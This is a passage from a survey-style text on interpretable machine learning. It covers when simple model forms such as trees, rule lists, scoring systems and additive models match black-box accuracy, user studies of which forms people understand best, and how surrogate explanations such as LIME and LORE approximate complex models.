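The real difference between the models depends on where the noise comes from. If clerks miscoded the outcomes, the better model is still 5 points better for real patients, and the hospital could measure that difference with cleaner records. If the noise comes from chance events after discharge, the real difference is 3 points, and better record-keeping would not change it.

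### Problems with little noise

Breiman believed that accuracy generally requires complexity, and called the conflict between accuracy and simplicity the Occam dilemma. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the dilemma disappears when there is enough noise to produce many good models and the simple class can approximate the complex one. Rudin's example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York, using records that went back to the 1880s. The more complex methods, boosting and support vector machines, did no better than logistic regression.

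Rudin limits the argument to noisy problems. Recognising objects in images has almost no noise of this kind, because chance doesn't affect whether a given photograph contains a chair. Very complex neural networks dominate in image recognition and in language.

Rudin doesn't expect one form to be enough for every dataset, even among noisy problems. Linear models were about the best available for the manhole data, but many other problems need a slightly more complex model, such as an additive model or an optimized sparse tree. For example, the risk of reoffending should fall with age and then level off, which a linear model can't express. Rudin calls a model simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, so several forms can qualify.

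Low noise doesn't always require a complex model, though. *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees* (Schwartz, Berton and van Erven, 2026) includes two examples. In the first, the task is to predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, and a pruned CART tree classified 98.9% of the test cases correctly. In the second, the task is to predict whether x has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe. A set of eight rules, one for each line of three squares, is always right. But a pruned tree of at most ten levels that had to classify every board was right only 87.5% of the time, compared with 96.5% for a random forest.

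The tic-tac-toe rules have the same structure as the two-pairs pattern, and trees have the same difficulty with them. Many forms may come close to the best achievable accuracy when outcomes are noisy, but a form that doesn't suit the pattern is more likely to fall clearly short of it when there is little noise.

### A benchmark of 216 datasets

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, tested how accuracy varies across real data. They took a public collection of 450 datasets and removed those that were synthetic, had too many missing values or involved classification into more than two classes. This left 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a number, and 79 classification datasets.

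The benchmark has nine methods for regression and seven for classification, a total of 16 that counts the four used for both twice. The methods include linear and logistic regression, the lasso, single trees and two additive methods (the explainable boosting machine and IGANN). IGANN uses neural networks for its curves, which start as straight lines and bend only where the data require it. The benchmark also includes *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short mathematical formula, and *nearest neighbours*, which predicts from the most similar training cases. It has no rule lists, rule sets or scoring systems.

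For each dataset, the researchers trained every method on half the rows, tuned its settings on a quarter and tested it on the remaining quarter. They repeated this four times with different divisions. They ranked the methods on each dataset by explained variance for regression and by F1 score for classification. The F1 score combines the share of predicted positives that are correct with the share of actual positives that the model finds.

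In regression, a clear order emerged. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression were the most accurate. IGANN and a polynomial regression with a lasso penalty also ranked above the last group, which contained the linear methods, single trees and nearest neighbours. But the order changed with the type of data:

| Regression data | Relatively good | Relatively poor |
|---|---|---|
| Close to linear | nearly all methods | trees, nearest neighbours |
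| Strongly nonlinear | boosting machines, symbolic regression, IGANN | linear methods |
| No feature closely related to the outcome | trees, nearest neighbours | linear methods |
| Many features | lasso | nearest neighbours |
| Many rows | trees, nearest neighbours | symbolic regression |

The first row fits the theory that trees are inefficient on additive data, since a linear pattern is the simplest additive one.

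In classification, explainable boosting machines performed slightly better overall, and naive Bayes, a simple probability model, performed worst. The other five methods were statistically indistinguishable. Classifiers also performed more alike on noisier datasets, as we would expect from the Rashomon argument.

The ranking also depended on which cases the models were tested on. In a second regression test, Billa and colleagues left a quarter of the range of outcomes out of the training data and tested the models on that quarter. Ordinary linear regression and trees fell in the ranking, while the lasso and nearest neighbours rose. This is easy to explain for trees, because a leaf can only predict an average of training outcomes.

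Boosting machines came first in a comparison that didn't hold the forms to an equal level of simplicity. The researchers limited trees to a depth of 6, or at most 64 leaves, but allowed a boosting machine a curve for every feature and up to two interactions between pairs of features, so it wasn't always purely additive. An earlier study by the developers of IGANN found that their method could beat boosting machines, especially on small datasets. Billa and colleagues say the results differ because the earlier study didn't allow boosting machines any interactions. The winner therefore depends partly on how much complexity the researchers allow each form.

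### Predicting the best form in advance

If the best form varies, a modeller would like to know which one to use before trying them all. Billa and colleagues trained a random forest to predict how well the methods would do on a dataset, using characteristics such as its size, noise and distance from linearity.

The characteristics explained 64% of the variation in difficulty between regression datasets, but only 28% between classification datasets. The random forest was also used to predict the difference in accuracy between each pair of methods. It failed for most pairs of classifiers, and its predictions were often worse than using the average difference every time. Measuring accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on predicted probabilities, instead of the F1 score didn't reveal a clearer pattern.

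The three characteristics that mattered most in regression were the strongest correlation between any single feature and the outcome, the error from predicting each case by its nearest neighbour, and the average error of a fitted linear regression. The last two are errors of simple models, so calculating them already involves trying two of the forms. It isn't surprising that they help to predict how well those forms and similar ones will do.

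Billa and colleagues conclude that the best classifier depends on the detailed arrangement of the classes in each dataset, which broad characteristics don't capture. But many classifiers may be about equally good, in which case chance differences in how the data were split decide which one comes first, and no characteristic could predict it. The overlap between the classifiers' results makes this plausible. The smaller number of classification datasets also makes any real pattern harder to find.

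Both explanations are reasons to try several forms. Rules of thumb from artificial data are a poor substitute for doing so. A 2021 study by Scholz and Wimmer found that nearest neighbours ranked high on small synthetic datasets with many features, but small real datasets with many features were among those where it did badly.

### Trees against rule lists

Schwartz and colleagues compared trees with rule lists, which the benchmark did not do. They studied *partially interpretable* models, which classify some cases themselves and pass the rest to a black box. A model's *coverage* is the share of cases it classifies itself. Earlier work by Frost and colleagues had favoured lists over trees, but it compared one model of each kind, and the two could have different coverage. Schwartz and colleagues compared trees and lists at equal coverage, across the whole range of coverage. They tuned both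 by cross-validation and averaged the results over ten random splits of each of 13 datasets.

The table shows nine of the datasets, with ordinary CART trees. A positive number means that the tree was more accurate.

| Dataset | Rows | Tree's advantage in points |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 270 | +3.15 |
| Radar signals | 351 | +3.22 |
| Diabetes | 768 | +1.89 |
| Car ratings | 1,728 | −1.27 |
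| Spam | 4,601 | −0.51 |
| Reoffending | 6,172 | +0.77 |
| Credit risk | 10,459 | −0.05 |
| Income | 32,561 | −0.02 |
| Bank marketing, with call length | 41,188 | +0.40 |

On the other four datasets, the difference was at most 0.40 points. Averaged over all the datasets, trees led by 0.61 to 0.96 points, depending on how the algorithm chose its splits. Most of this lead came from the two smallest datasets, and without them it was about 0.15 to 0.4 points. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of a real difference.

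That conclusion is slightly too strong for one of the three splitting methods, whose average lead is more than twice its standard error. But this average leaves out the car ratings, where lists did better than both other kinds of tree. The result also doesn't extend far beyond lists and trees. Every rule list is a one-sided tree, so the two should often perform alike, and passing difficult cases to a black box makes their performance even more similar.

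Differences between algorithms for the same form can be much larger. On Monk 2, where GOSDT had also found a better tree than CART, Schwartz and colleagues measured accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage and reported 72.5 for another exact search and 51.6 for CART. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, but Rudin objects that he was judging CART, not trees in general. Every benchmark that ranks forms has the same limitation, because it can only compare the models that particular algorithms found.

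### From accuracy to interpretability

None of these comparisons shows directly that interpretability varies with the dataset. Billa and colleagues chose not to compare interpretability across forms because no accepted measure works for all of them. They mention one attempt, by Kruschel and colleagues (2025), which ranked decision trees low even though trees are widely considered easy to interpret. The benchmark therefore compares size only within a form. For example, trees from GOSDT, the optimal-tree algorithm, were much smaller than ordinary trees and about as accurate, but took up to a hundred times as long to train.

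The accuracy rankings above are consistent with trees always being easier to read than additive models. To conclude that the most interpretable form varies between datasets, we also need an *accuracy floor*, the lowest accuracy at which a model is worth using, because otherwise the modeller could always choose a tree with two leaves. The relevant size is then the smallest number of parts that a form needs to reach the floor on a given dataset.

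The earlier counting pattern, "at least three of five symptoms", shows the effect. Suppose each symptom is independently present in half the patients. The table gives the smallest model of each form that reaches a given accuracy.

| Accuracy floor | Scoring system | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 weights | 6 leaves |
| 90% | 5 weights | 12 leaves |
| 95% | 5 weights | 17 leaves |
| 100% | 5 weights | 20 leaves |

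At an accuracy floor of 80%, the scoring system and the tree only need to check whether at least two of three chosen symptoms are present, which is right for 81.25% of patients. Raising the floor to 95% adds two weights to the scoring system and eleven leaves to the tree. For the switch pattern, the tree has the advantage. A four-leaf tree meets any floor, while no scoring system on the same features reaches 90% if all eight combinations are equally common.

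In the benchmark, polynomial regression was more accurate than the ordinary linear methods. It adds squares and products of the features to a linear model, so its equations had many more terms. Symbolic regression produced short formulas but lost accuracy relative to the other methods on large datasets. Tripling its search time made almost no difference on ten of them. Billa and colleagues attribute the lost accuracy to its penalty for long formulas, which kept it from choosing the more detailed ones that so much data could support.

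A defender of the class claim may be right that this only shows that long models are hard to read, and that trees might still be easier to read than other models of the same size. But a modeller rarely gets to choose between models of the same size. They choose among the models that reach the accuracy floor, and the dataset determines how large each of those has to be. The dataset therefore affects interpretability by changing which model is fitted, which doesn't show that the interpretability of a fixed model varies with the dataset.

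The floor may be absolute, for instance if the hospital has to find 95% of the patients who will return, or it may be relative to the best available model. If it is relative, the acceptable models are the Rashomon set of all the forms combined, and a form qualifies if at least one of its models in this set is short enough to read.

### When several forms are accurate enough

On many datasets, more than one form will qualify. Kruschel and colleagues compared interpretable models with black boxes on 20 datasets. Billa and colleagues report that a black box was the most accurate on 14 of them, but that its lead over the best interpretable models, mostly additive ones, was small. A strict floor would exclude the additive models on some of those 14 datasets, but allowing a margin of a few points might keep them on most. On the income data, the tree and the rule list differ by only 0.02 points,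 so almost any floor would include both or exclude both.

Accuracy can't settle the choice in such cases, so the modeller can choose the form that its readers find easiest. But two equally accurate models can treat the same person differently. Two of the scoring systems in the hospital's Rashomon set make one mistake each. The one that ignores age wrongly flags patient 5, a 54-year-old with diabetes. The other, which gives 1 point for each feature, misses patient 7, who has had three admissions but is under 70 and has no diabetes.

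Semenova, Chen and colleagues measured *pattern diversity*, the average number of cases on which two different sets of predictions from the Rashomon set disagree, and found that it tends to rise with noise in the outcomes. The datasets that give a modeller the most freedom to choose a readable form may therefore also be the ones where that choice changes the most individual predictions.

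## Which form do people understand best, and does that depend on the data?

Only experiments with people can show which form readers find easiest to understand. Most of these experiments use simulation tasks, in which participants see a model and a case and work out the model's prediction. In some, participants also work out how to change the prediction, and in others they only say which model they prefer.

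### Tables, trees and rules

In *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) compared decision tables, binary trees, ordinary if-then rules and oblique rules. A decision table lists combinations of conditions with the outcome for each, so that exactly one entry applies to any case. An oblique rule tests a weighted sum of features, for example "0.11 × age + 1.2 × admissions is above 9", which makes it close to a linear model.

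The participants were business students who had never used any of these forms. They classified cases, checked whether a model agreed with a statement, and judged whether two models were equivalent. They answered significantly more accurately, quickly and confidently with decision tables than with the other forms, and voted decision tables the easiest to use.

One form did best on every measure, as we would expect if interpretability were a property of the model class. But a table, a tree and a set of rules can all express the same function, so the students may have been responding to the layout. The study also used only one domain, so it can't show whether the order would change with other data. It might well change, because a full table for ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 entries, while a tree for the same features may need only a few leaves.

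In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016) studied only trees. They gave 69 people 98 questions about trees with 3 to 11 leaves, in a domain the participants already knew. The most important influence on difficulty was *question depth*, the depth of the deepest leaf a person has to reach to answer the question. Leaf counts and other common proxies don't measure question depth. It depends on both the tree and the question, since the same tree may require one test for one patient and seven for another.

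### Trees, logistic regression and neural networks

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest experiment to compare trees with linear models and networks. The researchers recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had fully tried. Each person worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression (a linear model that outputs a probability) and a neural network with three hidden units. Participants first calculated the prediction for one input, then saw the same input with one value changed and gave the new prediction, this time without blank spaces for redoing the arithmetic. Guessing would be right half the time.

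| Form | Calculated the prediction | Predicted the effect of a change | Got both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77.1% | 77.3% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression | 63.7% | 62.3% | 45.7% |
| Neural network | 59.8% | 53.7% | 36.2% |

Trees were clearly ahead in every column. Logistic regression beat the network in the last two columns, but its lead in the first wasn't statistically significant. After a change to the input, people did no better with the network than by guessing.

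Every model in the comparison classified its test data perfectly, so no form became easier to read by giving up accuracy. The four datasets were artificial, with two to five features named only by letters. Trees came first even though Slack and colleagues had rotated three of the datasets. The rotation probably put trees at a disadvantage, because a tree needs a staircase of splits to approximate a slanted boundary that a linear model can express with one inequality.

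The presentation favoured trees, however. Participants saw the tree as a diagram, but for the logistic regression they had to use a worksheet to multiply decimals, add the results, calculate 1/(1 + 2.7^(−total)) and answer yes if the result was at least 0.5. The formula is unnecessary, since its result is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero. A scoring system would remove the exponent and the decimals, so the experiment doesn't show that trees are easier than every kind of linear model.

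Slack and colleagues also tested a proxy that works for all three forms, the number of operations a computer performs to make one prediction. In their example tree, an input that needs five tests takes 17 operations and one that needs ten takes 32. People took longer as the count rose. They also made more mistakes with trees, but their mistakes showed no clear trend with the other two forms. The networks had the most operations, so Slack and colleagues accept that they can't tell whether people struggled with the networks themselves or with the length of the calculation.

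The published percentages combine the four datasets, so the order could be different on one of them. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025), Bell and colleagues reported in 2022 that interpretable models had no inherent advantage in explainability over black boxes in real public policy settings.

### Different trees for different data

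Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, used people's speed to search for the most interpretable tree. They trained 500 trees on each of two datasets and considered only the accurate ones. Trees had to be at least 95% accurate at predicting whether mushrooms are poisonous, and at least 80% accurate at predicting from census data who earns more than $50,000 a year.

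In each round, the participants made eight predictions with one tree. An algorithm then used their response times to choose the next tree to test, favouring trees that relied on similar features to those that had produced fast responses, and trees whose response times were still uncertain. After ten rounds, the search had reached a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths on the mushroom data, and one with the fewest features on the census data. The algorithm was not given any of these measures.

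Lage and colleagues conclude that different proxies matter to people on different datasets, but the evidence is thin. Nine people took part for the mushroom data and seven for the census data, all graduate students or postdocs in machine learning, and the differences in response time weren't statistically significant. The researchers ran one search per dataset and tested only ten trees in each, so a second search might have given a different result. An earlier pilot used more people, 33 for one tree and 24 for another. Their average times were 31.6 and 30.9 seconds, but individual times varied too much to show whether the trees differed.

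The experiment also used only trees, so it can't show that the best class varies, though it suggests that the right proxy varies within a class.

Their computer simulations give a stronger reason not to rely on one proxy. The best tree by one count, such as the number of nodes, could rank far lower by another, such as the number of features. Measuring the right quantity on a few cases worked better than measuring the wrong one on a thousand. A hospital choosing between two trees might therefore learn more by timing some nurses as they use each tree on a few patients than by counting leaves.

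### When people prefer longer rules

People don't always prefer the model that is easiest to apply. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On cognitive preferences and the plausibility of rule-based models*, call a model more *comprehensible* if people make fewer mistakes when applying it, and more *plausible* if people are more likely to accept it. They studied plausibility in five online experiments, with 390 people and 2,958 judgments in total.

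In the first experiment, people saw pairs of rules, one short and one long, that covered about the same number of cases. The table gives the correlation between a rule's length and people's preference for it. A positive number means people tended to prefer the longer rule.

| Subject of the rules | Judgments | Correlation | Correlation with a test on "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic accidents by country | 408 | 0.05 | – |
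| Quality of life in cities | 184 | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Film ratings | 160 | −0.01 | – |
| Mushrooms | 250 | 0.37 | 0.28 |

Only the correlations for cities and mushrooms were statistically significant in the first experiment. Fürnkranz and colleagues suspected that some people were misreading "and". Someone who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party usually means both groups, not only the people who are both. A person who reads a rule this way will think each extra condition widens it. A second experiment therefore added test questions about the logical meaning of "and". The preference for longer rules disappeared for cities but not for mushrooms.

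The test also changed who took part. The share of people who failed the entry quiz rose from 11% to 31% for cities and from 13% to 44% for mushrooms, so the remaining participants may have differed in other ways too.

Two mushroom rules show why a longer rule can be more convincing. One predicts that a mushroom is poisonous if it smells foul, and covers 2,160 poisonous mushrooms in the data. The other requires a white veil, closely spaced gills, no bruising, a single ring and a silky stalk above the ring, and covers 2,192. The first is much quicker to apply, but the second reads more like a description of a kind of mushroom. The form people understand best can therefore differ from the form they accept.

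A third experiment kept the rules the same but gave people more information about the data. For the film ratings, people now saw how many films met each rule's conditions and how often the rule was right. The correlation between a rule's accuracy and people's preference rose from 0.00 to 0.24. The number of films behind the rule made no significant difference, even though an accuracy of 53% is less reliable when it comes from 55 films than from 995. So what people know about a dataset can change how plausible they find a rule, even when the rule stays the same.

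Readers' prior knowledge of the subject may also matter. Fürnkranz and colleagues describe an earlier study by Allahyari and Lavesson, in which students found larger models easier to understand for data about labour but smaller ones easier for data about contact lenses. Allahyari and Lavesson thought this was because the students knew something about labour and little about contact lenses, so the difference between the datasets may partly reflect what the students already knew.

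### Weights for wine, rules for mushrooms

The best evidence that the easiest form to understand depends on the data comes from *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026). They trained a neural network on each of two datasets, one about wine quality and one about whether mushrooms are edible, each with six features. They explained each network with either a tree of depth 2 or 3 or the weights of a logistic regression, 3 or 6 of which were nonzero. On the cases shown, each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time.

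The analysis covers 340 people recruited online, after another 300 had failed a screening test. Each participant saw weights, a tree or a random mixture of the two. They predicted the network's output for 40 cases and then tried to reverse it for 40 cases by changing one feature. They could see the explanation on some trials and had to remember it on others.

Rawshan and colleagues report three highly significant differences between weights and trees:

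| Dataset | Task | Weights | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | Predict from memory | 72.3% | 63.9% |
| Wine | Reverse the prediction | 43.6% | 26.8% |
| Mushrooms | Predict with the explanation visible | 65.6% | 78.7% |

They conclude that weights suit the wine data, where the relationships are closer to linear, and that trees suit the mushroom data. This agrees with the theory that trees represent additive patterns inefficiently.

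The table doesn't show the order switching between datasets within a single task, though. People did better with weights on wine when they predicted from memory, and better with trees on mushrooms when they could see the explanation. When they had to reverse a prediction, they did better with weights on wine and about equally well with both forms on mushrooms. The gap between the forms therefore seems to vary with the dataset, but the published analysis doesn't test this directly.

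The datasets also differed in several ways. The mushroom data had more nonlinear relationships, but the mushroom tree also had two fewer leaves than the wine tree, which would make it easier to read regardless of why it was smaller.

The low score for reversing predictions with the wine tree, 26.8%, may reflect how poorly the tree matched the network more than how well people understood the tree. Rawshan and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it changed the network's output. Someone could read the tree perfectly, move a value just past one of its thresholds and still fail because the network's boundary was elsewhere. In the study's computer simulation of readers, moving values across the tree's thresholds worked very badly on the wine data.

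### How people read weights

Rawshan and colleagues first interviewed 24 students as they worked and found that they read weights in two ways. Some did rough arithmetic, multiplying the larger values by their weights and adding the results. Others remembered only which features raise or lower the prediction and estimated the rest without calculating.

The researchers then built a computer model of a reader, with limited memory and a penalty for time, and fitted it to the participants' answers. Across the 12 experimental conditions, its accuracy in the prediction task had a correlation of 0.91 with theirs. The table shows how often the simulated reader predicted correctly with each way of reading weights.

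| Way of reading weights | Wine | Mushrooms |
|---|---|---|
| Rough arithmetic | 48.1% | 62.7% |
| General impressions | 73.3% | 52.8% |

Rawshan and colleagues attribute the difference to the numbers in the wine data, which are larger and harder to add mentally. The dataset can therefore affect how people read a linear model even if the number of weights stays the same. A modeller could remove some of this effect by changing the units or using a scoring system.

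When people could no longer see the tree, their accuracy fell from 78.7% to 63.9% on mushrooms and from 74.8% to 63.9% on wine. With weights, hiding the explanation made no significant difference. A tree may therefore work better as a chart on a ward wall than as a rule that doctors have to remember. The larger models weren't significantly harder than the smaller ones, but the range of sizes was narrow.

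### Finance staff and AI researchers

Lumadjeng, Birbil and Acar (2026), in *How Simple Can It Get?*, compared the preferences of two professions. They started with an equation that multiplies features together, each raised to some power, and simplified it in several ways. In their example, the risk of credit-card default depends on

utilization^1.4 × months employed^(−0.9) × age^(−0.4)

A *scorecard* gives 5 points for high utilization, 3 for a short time in employment and 1 for low age. A *tally* gives 1 point for each. A *directional rule* keeps the actual values but replaces each power with 1 or −1, so only the direction of each effect remains. People see it as a sentence that predicts default when utilization is high, employment is short and age is low.

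The participants saw all three simplified forms and a shortened equation for two real datasets, one on loan defaults and one on fraud. Of the 36 respondents, 14 had a background in finance or risk, including three who also did AI research, and 20 were AI researchers only. The other two had neither background and are not included in the comparison.

Between 92% and 100% of answers to the comprehension questions were correct for every form. People also rated all three simplified forms as easier than the equation. But the two groups differed in which form they would use in practice:

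| Preferred form | Finance and risk | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Directional rule | 57% | 18% |
| Scorecard or tally | 29% | 72% |
| Equation | 14% | 10% |

These percentages combine the choices for both datasets, so for the 14 finance staff, 57% is 16 of 28 choices. Familiarity doesn't seem to explain the result, because finance already uses scorecards and tallies, yet the AI researchers were the ones who preferred them.

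Nearly everyone answered the comprehension questions correctly for every form, so the test was too easy to show whether some forms are easier to use than others. The questions covered only how a stated condition affects the prediction, such as whether high interest makes default more likely. Asking people to calculate a prediction would probably have revealed larger differences. The sentence for the directional rule gives no cut-offs, so a reader can't use it to work out the prediction for a borderline applicant, but anyone can add up a scorecard once they know which values count as high.

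The participants also chose without seeing how accurate the forms were. Lumadjeng and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when a model finds most of the rare positive cases with few false alarms. A random ranking would score about 0.10 on the loan data and 0.09 on the fraud data.

| Dataset | Equation | Directional rule | Scorecard | Tally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
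| Loan default | 0.885 | 0.642 | 0.329 | 0.300 |
| Fraud | 0.647 | 0.639 | 0.333 | 0.291 |

The finance staff could use their favourite form on the fraud data with almost no loss of accuracy, but on the loan data they would lose much of the equation's accuracy. The form that the AI researchers preferred did badly on both. A scorecard designed for the task would probably do better, because Lumadjeng and colleagues split most features at their median instead of looking for the best cut-offs. Still, the example shows how requiring a minimum accuracy can make the choice depend on the data, even if each group always prefers the same form.

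Different models of the same form may also suit different readers. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) examines how to choose the additive model that best serves a particular user from several with similar accuracy.

### Separating the data, the task and the reader

The table shows how much each study varied. "Pooled" means that the main results combine the datasets.

| Study | Forms | Datasets | Tasks | Readers |
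|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huysmans and colleagues | tables, trees, two kinds of rules | one | classify, check, compare | business students |
| Piltaver and colleagues | trees | one | six kinds of question | data-mining experts and novices |
| Slack and colleagues | trees, regression, networks | four, pooled | predict, predict after a change | online participants |
| Lage and colleagues | trees | two | predict | machine-learning researchers |
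| Fürnkranz and colleagues | rules | four | choose the more plausible rule | online participants |
| Rawshan and colleagues | trees, weights | two | predict, reverse, with or without the explanation | online participants |
| Lumadjeng and colleagues | four forms of one equation | two, pooled for preferences | answer questions, rate, choose | finance staff and AI researchers |

The effect of the task is the easiest to isolate. When Rawshan and colleagues hid the tree, the participants, the dataset and the tree stayed the same, so the fall in accuracy must come from having to remember it. The finance study isolates the effect of the reader's profession fairly well, since both professions saw the same models and answered the same questions. But it had few participants, and the two professions differed mainly in what they preferred rather than what they understood.

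The effect of the data is harder to isolate. Fürnkranz and colleagues asked the same kind of question about rules on four subjects, but people may know more about cities than about mushrooms. In the studies by Lage's and Rawshan's groups, a new dataset also meant a new fitted model, so their results can support dependence through fitting but not dependence at a fixed model. The film experiment comes closest to testing dependence at a fixed model, because it kept the rules fixed and changed what people knew about the data, but it measured only plausibility.

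### An experiment to test the pair claim

A direct test would need two datasets with the same columns, and models of both forms that are equally accurate on each. Suppose two hospitals record the same five symptoms, A to E. In the first, patients return under the earlier counting pattern (at least three of the five). In the second, they return if they have A, or if they have B together with either C or both D and E. A scoring system and a tree can each express both patterns exactly:

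| Hospital | Scoring system | Smallest tree |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 point per symptom, threshold 3 | 20 leaves |
| Second | 5, 3, 2, 1 and 1 points, threshold 5 | 6 leaves |

The researchers would randomly assign people to four groups, one for each combination of hospital and form. Everyone would see the same 16 patients, chosen so that half return under each pattern. Participants would predict each outcome with the model in view, then name one symptom whose change would reverse it. The researchers would record accuracy and time, and would score answers against the model each person saw so that a poor match with some other model couldn't affect the result.

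If people clearly understand the same form best at both hospitals, the results are consistent with the class claim for these patterns. If they understand the scoring system best at the first hospital and the tree best at the second, the best form depends on the data through their effect on the fitted models. If the same form is best at both hospitals but by very different margins, the data affect how interpretable each form is but not which one to choose.

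The experiment would have to be larger than most of those above. If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, it would need about 70 people in each of its four groups, or 280 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between the two hospitals' gaps.

A second part would keep the model fixed and vary the data. Everyone would get the six-leaf tree, but half would practise on patients from a ward where 90% have symptom A, and half on patients from a ward where only 10% do. If the other symptoms are each present in half the patients, independently of one another, the tree takes an average of 1.19 tests per patient on the first ward and 2.69 on the second. The first group should therefore be faster, but someone who thinks interpretability is a property of the model class could reply that this group only had easier patients.

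To answer this, both groups would end by working through the same new patients, first from memory and then with the tree in view. If they do equally well, the ward affected only how much work it took to use the tree. If the first group does worse because it rarely needed the lower branches, the ward also affected how much of the same model people understood.

To test whether the reader's background also matters, the researchers could run both parts with nurses and with data analysts. Half of each group would see the real names of the symptoms, and the other half would see only letters. If nurses do better relative to analysts only when they see the real names, the likely reason is their medical knowledge. If the difference between the professions is the same with letters, it more likely comes from how used they are to reading trees or adding up scores.

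## Which form should explain a model that is itself too complex to read?

Suppose the hospital already uses a random forest of 500 trees, or has bought a neural network from a company that keeps its workings secret. Nobody can read either model, but the hospital can train a *surrogate*, a simple model that people can read, on the complex model's predictions rather than on the patients' actual outcomes. A *global* surrogate approximates the complex model for all patients, while a *local* one approximates it only for patients similar to the one whose prediction needs explaining.

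The surrogate's form has to suit the pattern the complex model has learned, which may differ from the pattern in the data.

### The usual objective

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). Let f be the complex model, x the patient and G the form of the surrogate. LIME looks for the g in G that minimizes

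L(f, g, x) + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) measures the surrogate's complexity and L measures its disagreement with f:

L(f, g, x) = Σ w(z) × (f(z) − g(z))², with w(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

The sum is over artificial cases z, which LIME creates by altering x, for example by deleting words from a text or greying out patches of an image. D is the distance between z and x. A case at distance σ has a weight of 0.37, and one at 2σ has 0.02. A global surrogate can use the same objective with cases from a dataset, all weighted equally.

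In principle, G can be any readable form. Ribeiro and colleagues mention linear models, trees and rule lists, but their experiments use only linear models with at most K nonzero weights. They suggest estimating how faithful several forms are and choosing the best for the given dataset and classifier. They left this for future work because linear explanations had worked well in their tests.

Most later methods also fix the form in advance. *Tree extraction* fits a tree to the complex model's predictions, often with an ordinary algorithm such as CART. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) uses rules instead. An anchor is a set of conditions that nearly guarantees the prediction, much like the probabilistic sufficient reasons discussed earlier. In the paper's user study, people predicted the complex model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort when given anchors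 than when given linear explanations.

*Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2018) introduced LORE, which derives rules from a decision tree. LORE starts with copies of the case and repeatedly mixes and alters them, keeping those that stay close to the original. Half of the final set should have the same prediction as the original and half the opposite one. LORE fits a tree to this set and reports the original case's path as a rule. It also reports the paths to the opposite prediction that require the fewest changes to the case.

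In one example, a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800 is refused a loan. The rule given for the refusal is "aged 25 or under, clerk, income at most 900". The clerk would get the loan with an income above 900 or a different job.

Guidotti and colleagues compared LORE with LIME on three datasets. Each entry below gives the percentage of times the surrogate matched the complex model's prediction for the case it was explaining, with LORE's figure first.

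| Complex model | German credit | Reoffending (COMPAS) | Census income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.5 / 88.0 | 94.1 / 82.6 | 90.1 / 82.4 |
| Neural network | 98.0 / 100 | 98.7 / 90.2 | 91.8 / 99.8 |
| Support vector machine | 100 / 96.6 | 99.7 / 90.0 | 98.5 / 98.7 |

LORE did better in six of the nine comparisons, including all three on the reoffending data, while LIME did better in two of the three on the income data. The methods also generate their artificial cases differently, so we can't tell from the table how much of the difference in results comes from the form of explanation.

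They also tried a single global tree for each dataset. Its fidelity (F1 score) was 0.935 on the reoffending data but only 0.571 on the German credit data. A single tree can therefore summarize a complex model much better on some datasets than on others, although the complex models also differed because they were trained separately on each dataset.

### When two features matter together

Suppose that, for patients with fewer than two earlier admissions, the hospital's complex model gives a 90% probability of readmission to diabetics aged 70 or over and 10% to everyone else. If the four kinds of patient have equal weight, the best linear surrogate is

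−0.1 + 0.4 × (70 or over) + 0.4 × diabetes

| Patient | Complex model | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 70 or over, diabetes | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 70 or over, no diabetes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Under 70, diabetes | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Under 70, no diabetes | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The surrogate always adds 40 percentage points for diabetes, whereas the complex model adds 80 for older patients and nothing for younger ones. The rule "70 or over and diabetic" describes exactly who gets the high probability.

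With a cut-off of 0.5, the linear surrogate still classifies all four kinds of patient correctly. Someone who checked only whether the two models agree would give it a perfect score and miss that the effects are wrong.

Giving more weight to similar patients changes the error but doesn't remove it. For an older diabetic, if each feature that differs multiplies a neighbour's weight by w, both effects are 0.8/(1 + w). As w approaches zero, they approach 0.8, which is correct if only one feature changes. But the surrogate's prediction for a younger patient without diabetes then approaches −0.7. LIME's surrogate may also degenerate as the neighbourhood width σ approaches zero, as Gaudel, Galárraga and colleagues (2022) found in *s-LIME*.

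In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) trained a random forest on records of the Titanic's passengers. The model gave a two-year-old boy in second class a 96.4% chance of survival. LIME gave his age a negative effect, while SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, gave it a positive one.

A third method, Break Down, fixes the passenger's features one at a time and records how the average prediction changes. Fixing second class before age lowered the boy's chance by 7 points, because most second-class passengers were adults. Fixing it after age raised his chance by 48 points, because most children travelled in third class. The effect of second class depends on age, so neither number describes it alone. Gosiewska and Biecek's method, iBreakDown, reports age and class together as a single contribution of 53.5 points.

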